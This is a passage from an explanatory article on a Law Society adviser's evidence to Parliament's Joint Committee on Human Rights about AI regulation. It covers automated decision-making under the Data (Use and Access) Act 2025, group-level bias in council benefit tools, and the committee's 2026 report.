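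The vote would be much harder to transfer to claimants scored by a council's tool. Wong's students could stop a recording because it depended on their consent. A council normally relies on its official functions as the legal ground for processing claims, so claimants could not vote to switch the tool off. The right to erasure does not apply to data that the council needs for an official task. Claimants could object to the scoring, but the council could continue if it had compelling grounds.

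Somebody would also have to run the group and pay for it. Students already had Teams accounts and a shared class, while claimants may never meet and have more urgent things to do. Wong acknowledges that who maintains a commons can affect whether people trust it, and says organisers should consult the members and take expert advice before deciding how to host it. She leaves open how it would be funded in the long term. The council would be the obvious source of money, but claimants might not want to discuss their complaints on a platform it controls.

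## Evidence to Parliament and work for the Law Society

Wong researched how people could make better use of existing data protection law. On 17 December 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked her whether existing law could cope with AI, a question it had been looking into since July. Wong answered on behalf of the Law Society. According to the Society's *Westminster update*, she highlighted the need to address harms from AI.

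### How to regulate AI

Wong said governments face three main difficulties. The first is how much to regulate. Too little regulation leaves justice and human rights without safeguards, while too much could hold back innovation and make the UK a "taker" of other countries' technology. The second is whether to write rules for each sector or for the whole economy. Sector rules draw on sector expertise but can fragment protection. The third is how to define AI. A very technical definition may not work well, and a very broad one could cover "more traditional machine learning" and low-risk tools.

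The council's benefits tool might use a simple statistical model, but a wrong flag could still leave a claimant without rent money. If Parliament defined AI in a way that left out older methods, the law could miss many of the systems that affect people most. A broad definition with light duties for low-risk uses would avoid this and fit the Law Society's general position. Wong told the committee that the Society wants regulation based on risk and on principles such as fairness, accountability and explainability, with assessments that make fairness and accountability measurable.

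"Measurable" sets a demanding standard, and because measures of fairness can conflict, somebody would still have to choose which to use. Wong did not say who should choose, who should carry out the assessments or what should happen to a system that fails. The Turing workbooks leave most of these decisions to the project team, but a law could give them to a regulator.

The chair also asked whether the UK needs new legislation. Wong described what good regulation would contain without saying whether it requires an Act of Parliament. She came closest to arguing for one when Baroness Lawrence asked about the EU's AI Act, which Wong praised as an early attempt to recognise and regulate AI's potential harms. The AI Act bans practices such as social scoring and some uses of emotion recognition. If the UK allowed uses that the EU bans, she said, it would depart from the EU on values as well as on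 regulation.

She also reported complaints that the EU's requirements are uncertain and that some of the technical standards that organisations need are unavailable. The EU law applies to UK organisations that supply AI to the EU or whose systems produce outputs used there. It would not normally protect someone claiming housing benefit from an English council. A supplier might therefore have to meet stricter requirements for a French customer than for the council.

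### Patterns that individual cases do not reveal

Sir Desmond Swayne had earlier asked whether AI's generalisations about people differed from what economists have always done with statistics. In her most useful point for public bodies, Wong replied that an automated system might be broadly free from bias in individual cases and still produce unfair group-wide patterns that nobody can spot.

Suppose the council's tool flags everyone who has moved home in the past year. An officer who opens one of these files sees a recent move, which is reasonable to check. But if 30% of claimants in one ethnic group have moved and only 10% in another, the tool flags the first group three times as often. Under equality law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the council can show the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant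 would need figures for both groups to raise the issue, which her own file does not contain.

Lefley gave the committee the example of facial recognition software that police had used for over a year to search for suspects. She said that the Home Office had just released evidence on the software, and that it was 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women. Police do not have to tell the people they arrest that they used it, so a woman may never learn that the software contributed to the case against her.

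Hooper added that developers can design a system to be fair to individuals or fair to groups, but rarely both. She called many such choices political and wanted organisations to explain them. Wong and her co-authors ask project teams for much the same explanation in their fairness workbook.

### Why informing people is not enough

Baroness Kennedy asked whether data protection law does enough to ensure that public authorities disclose their use of AI. Hooper said it does not. Wong replied that "just informing is insufficient" where human rights and justice are at stake, and that data protection law alone does not prevent unethical use.

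A council could write to every claimant to say that it uses automated tools to help check claims, without saying how often the tools make mistakes or whether anyone has tested them for discrimination. The letter would not give claimants any power to stop the council using the tools.

Wong said that data protection law informs people, but also that people may not know a system is in use. These statements can both be true because an organisation can publish the required information without many people reading it, as Wong had found with university policies on recording tutorials.

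This argument is probably Wong's as well as her employer's, because her thesis had already criticised a system that leaves people to protect their own data. The Law Society has taken a similar position on court documents that lawyers prepare with AI. Sareen (2026), in *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use*, reported that the Society broadly supported greater transparency but thought disclosure rules insufficient without guidance, training and governance.

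Hooper's own objection was that legal protection depends on the type of data a system uses. She said that data protection law does not cover proxy data, which is information that stands in for a characteristic such as race. That is too broad if she meant all such data, because a claimant's postcode is still personal data, which the council must use lawfully. But the law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity or health, and a postcode does not usually qualify, even if it predicts the claimant's ethnicity well.

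### What the 2025 Act changed

Wong then summarised how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changes the rules on automated decision-making. The Act became law in June 2025, but these changes took effect only on 5 February 2026, seven weeks after the hearing. They apply to significant decisions (those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone) made without meaningful human involvement.

| | Old rules | Rules since 5 February 2026 |
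|---|---|---|
| Most personal data | An organisation could automate the decision only with explicit consent, for a contract with the person, or where the law required or authorised it | An organisation can use almost any lawful ground |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | It needed explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest | Similar restrictions remain |
| Safeguards | People could ask for a human to reconsider, with details that varied by the ground used | People can get information, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the decision |

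Wong told the committee that under the changes "no individual consent is required for ADM". That is correct for most personal data, but organisations could already rely on a contract or legal authority instead of consent. Consent was never a good basis for deciding benefit claims, because people who need the money can hardly refuse.

She then said that "a legitimate basis" can justify the use of personal data by AI systems. This sounds like a reference to legitimate interests, a legal ground that lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a genuine need that the person's interests do not override. A company can now rely on that ground for many automated decisions. A public authority cannot rely on it when performing its official tasks, and the 2025 Act did not change this. It can rely on it only for other activities, as a university might when raising money from former students.

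So if Wong meant legitimate interests, her summary was accurate for companies but misleading for most government work. She may have meant only that an organisation needs some lawful ground, which would be correct for both companies and government. The transcript is uncorrected and her answer was short, so it would be unfair to give the exact wording much weight.

The council usually relies on its official functions as its legal ground. Under the old rules, it would usually also have needed a law that required or authorised the automated decision. The Act therefore loosened the rules more for companies than for councils. Many housing benefit claims include information about disability, and the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply if the tool used this information to make a decision by itself.

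The Act does make it easier for public authorities to get data from others. It created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", for which an organisation does not have to weigh its purpose against the interests of the person concerned. One covers giving data to a body that says it needs the data for an official task. The council could not use this ground itself, but a letting agent could use it to answer the council's request for a tenant's details. The agent would still have to decide whether the disclosure was necessary, but would not have to weigh it against the tenant's interests. An organisation cannot use a recognised legitimate interest as its ground for a significant automated decision.

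Hooper said campaign groups think the Act "watered down" the previous protections. The groups have a strong case on decisions by companies, which now have many more ways to justify automation. For public bodies, more depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An officer who approves every suspension the tool suggests would probably not be meaningfully involved. But ministers can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so they could narrow or widen the protection without a new Act.

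The police and other law enforcement bodies have similar rules, but they can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

### What the other witnesses wanted

Hooper and Lefley made more specific demands than Wong. Both wanted a stronger duty to publish ATRS records, and Lefley also wanted public bodies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision about them. Both supported a bill by Lord Clement-Jones that would make public authorities carry out algorithmic impact assessments. Hooper also backed a bill by Lord Holmes that would create an AI authority, though she thought the government should introduce such legislation itself.

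Lefley saw the AI authority as a compromise between sector rules and general ones. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities, and the new body would look for gaps between them. This would address one of Wong's three difficulties, but Wong did not comment on the proposal.

At the end, the committee asked each witness for two recommendations. Lefley chose transparency and "proactive and concrete" checks on human rights, starting in the public sector. Hooper chose the two bills and told the committee to "be brave". Wong asked the government to draw on the experience of solicitors and others in the legal profession, and to keep leading international discussions of AI, justice and human rights.

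Wong's choices would do the least for a benefit claimant, but they are weak evidence that she opposed the others' proposals. She could make only two and was representing solicitors, so her choices more likely reflect the Law Society's priorities that day. The committee put its question about specific transparency mechanisms to Hooper rather than to her. Wong had already called for measurable assessments, and the workbooks she co-wrote explain at length how to assess a system's impact.

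Hooper and Wong differed more clearly over the pace of regulation. Hooper said the UK was probably about ten years behind the technology. She objected that risk-based rules are backward-looking, because lawmakers identify what has already caused harm and then wait for the next harmful product. She thought rights-based rules might work better. Wong said regulation is slow by design and that this "is not a bad thing". In her view, regulation can give organisations the legal certainty they need to adopt technology early.

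Hooper's objection is strongest against a fixed list of dangerous uses, since Parliament cannot list products that do not exist yet. It is weaker against a duty to assess each system before using it, because the assessment can consider new risks. Wong is right that clear rules can encourage adoption, but people can suffer harm before the rules are in place. Lefley suggested putting principles in an Act and the detail in codes of practice, as Parliament did for police interviews. Ministers or regulators could then update the detail without another Act.

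The other two witnesses also wanted to make developers share responsibility with the organisations that use their systems. Lefley compared AI to knives, noting that different laws restrict making, selling and carrying them. Hooper warned that US insurers were asking to exclude AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If suppliers are uninsured and their contracts pass responsibility to the customer, taxpayers could have to pay for a faulty council tool. Hooper suggested that public bodies write human rights requirements into their contracts, which they could do now.

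### AI in the justice system

Most of Wong's work for the Law Society concerns lawyers and courts, which matter to people challenging a public body. The Ministry of Justice has an action plan for adopting AI across the justice system. Wong told the committee that AI tools can speed up cases by helping lawyers work through large, disorganised bundles of documents. The Law Society also works with LawtechUK, a ministry-funded programme, on technology that could improve access to justice.

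Wong was more cautious about using AI to interpret in court. The Society had responded to a House of Lords inquiry on this, and she described its questions about accuracy and about whether an AI system can count as an interpreter. A criminal defendant who does not understand the language of the court has a right to free help from an interpreter. If a court used a cheap system that mistranslated an answer, the defendant might not get a fair hearing despite formally receiving this help. Wong did not say whether she had written the Society's response.

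Hooper doubted that AI had yet improved access to justice. She cited research that found error rates of 17% to 30% in even the best legal research software, and said she had found several clear errors while preparing for the hearing. She wanted the government to try AI on powerful people, such as companies in the commercial courts and people avoiding tax, before using it on benefit claimants, because powerful people could afford to complain if it went wrong. This is a good way to find faults that affect everyone, but a tool that works well on company disputes could still fail on housing claims, so the government would have to test it again on those.

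Lefley raised the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices after faulty Horizon accounting software showed money missing from their branches. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant may have little chance of finding that evidence, since the prosecution or its supplier usually controls the system. Lefley said that criminal procedure still does not let the least powerful people properly examine computer evidence, and that AI will make such evidence more common.

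The Law Society has also argued against loosening the rules for lawyers who use AI. In 2025, the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where organisations could test AI products under supervision with some regulations relaxed. The Law Society's *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility* (2026) called for keeping the current regulation of legal services. It reported that two-thirds of lawyers already used AI but were unsure about the requirements for data security, oversight and liability. According to Adam Carey in Local Government Lawyer, the Society thought that uncertainty, cost, data and skills were bigger obstacles than regulation. Wong told the committee that her colleague Mia Leslie was leading this work. Leslie is the Society's adviser on technology law and digital transformation, according to a speaker profile for Hack the Law.

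The Society later welcomed the government's announcement of an advisory version of the lab, as Thorne (2026) reported on LawCareers.Net in June. In March, it had asked for more clarity on how the law deals with harm from AI (Sareen, 2026, *Law Society Chief Calls For More Clarity On AI Liability*). These are official statements by the Society, and they do not show how much Wong contributed.

The Society's June 2023 response to the government's AI white paper is even weaker evidence of her views, because she didn't join until that August, according to The Org, a directory of companies and their staff. Wong has also discussed her job and UK developments in AI on *Charity Law Conversations*, the law firm Winckworth Sherwood's podcast for charities and social enterprises.

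### The committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations among its 59 findings. The committee wanted an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and lighter ones for simple administrative tasks, which matches the approach Wong had recommended for the Law Society. The committee also wanted broad principles in the Act and details in codes of practice, much as Lefley had suggested.

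On transparency, the committee went further than Wong's testimony. Organisations would have to say when they use AI that can significantly affect people, and give a full and comprehensible explanation of its purpose. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers and users would both have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role. A council would therefore share responsibility with its vendor and could not rely only on the vendor's assurances.

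The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions. It said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. The 2025 Act already requires the involvement to be meaningful, so the main difficulty is how to define and check this. A regulator could compare how often officers reject the tool's suggestions, but a low figure might mean either that the officers are careless or that the tool is good, so the regulator would also have to check a sample of the decisions.

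The committee proposed banning some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions. The ban would also cover very powerful AI systems that could escape human control, which Wong had not discussed. The committee also wanted the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the UK has signed but not ratified. That would support Wong's call for international leadership, since it is hard for the UK to lead on an agreement it has not ratified.

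Wong's influence on these proposals is hard to trace. The Joint Committee on Human Rights received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, and many witnesses could have recommended a risk-based approach. Lefley's influence is easier to see, because the report's summary ends with her statement that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights", though she is identified only as "one witness".

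The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. It missed the deadline, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign organisation Open Rights Group published on 1 December. The signatories, including Lefley's organisation JUSTICE, urged the prime minister to introduce legislation.
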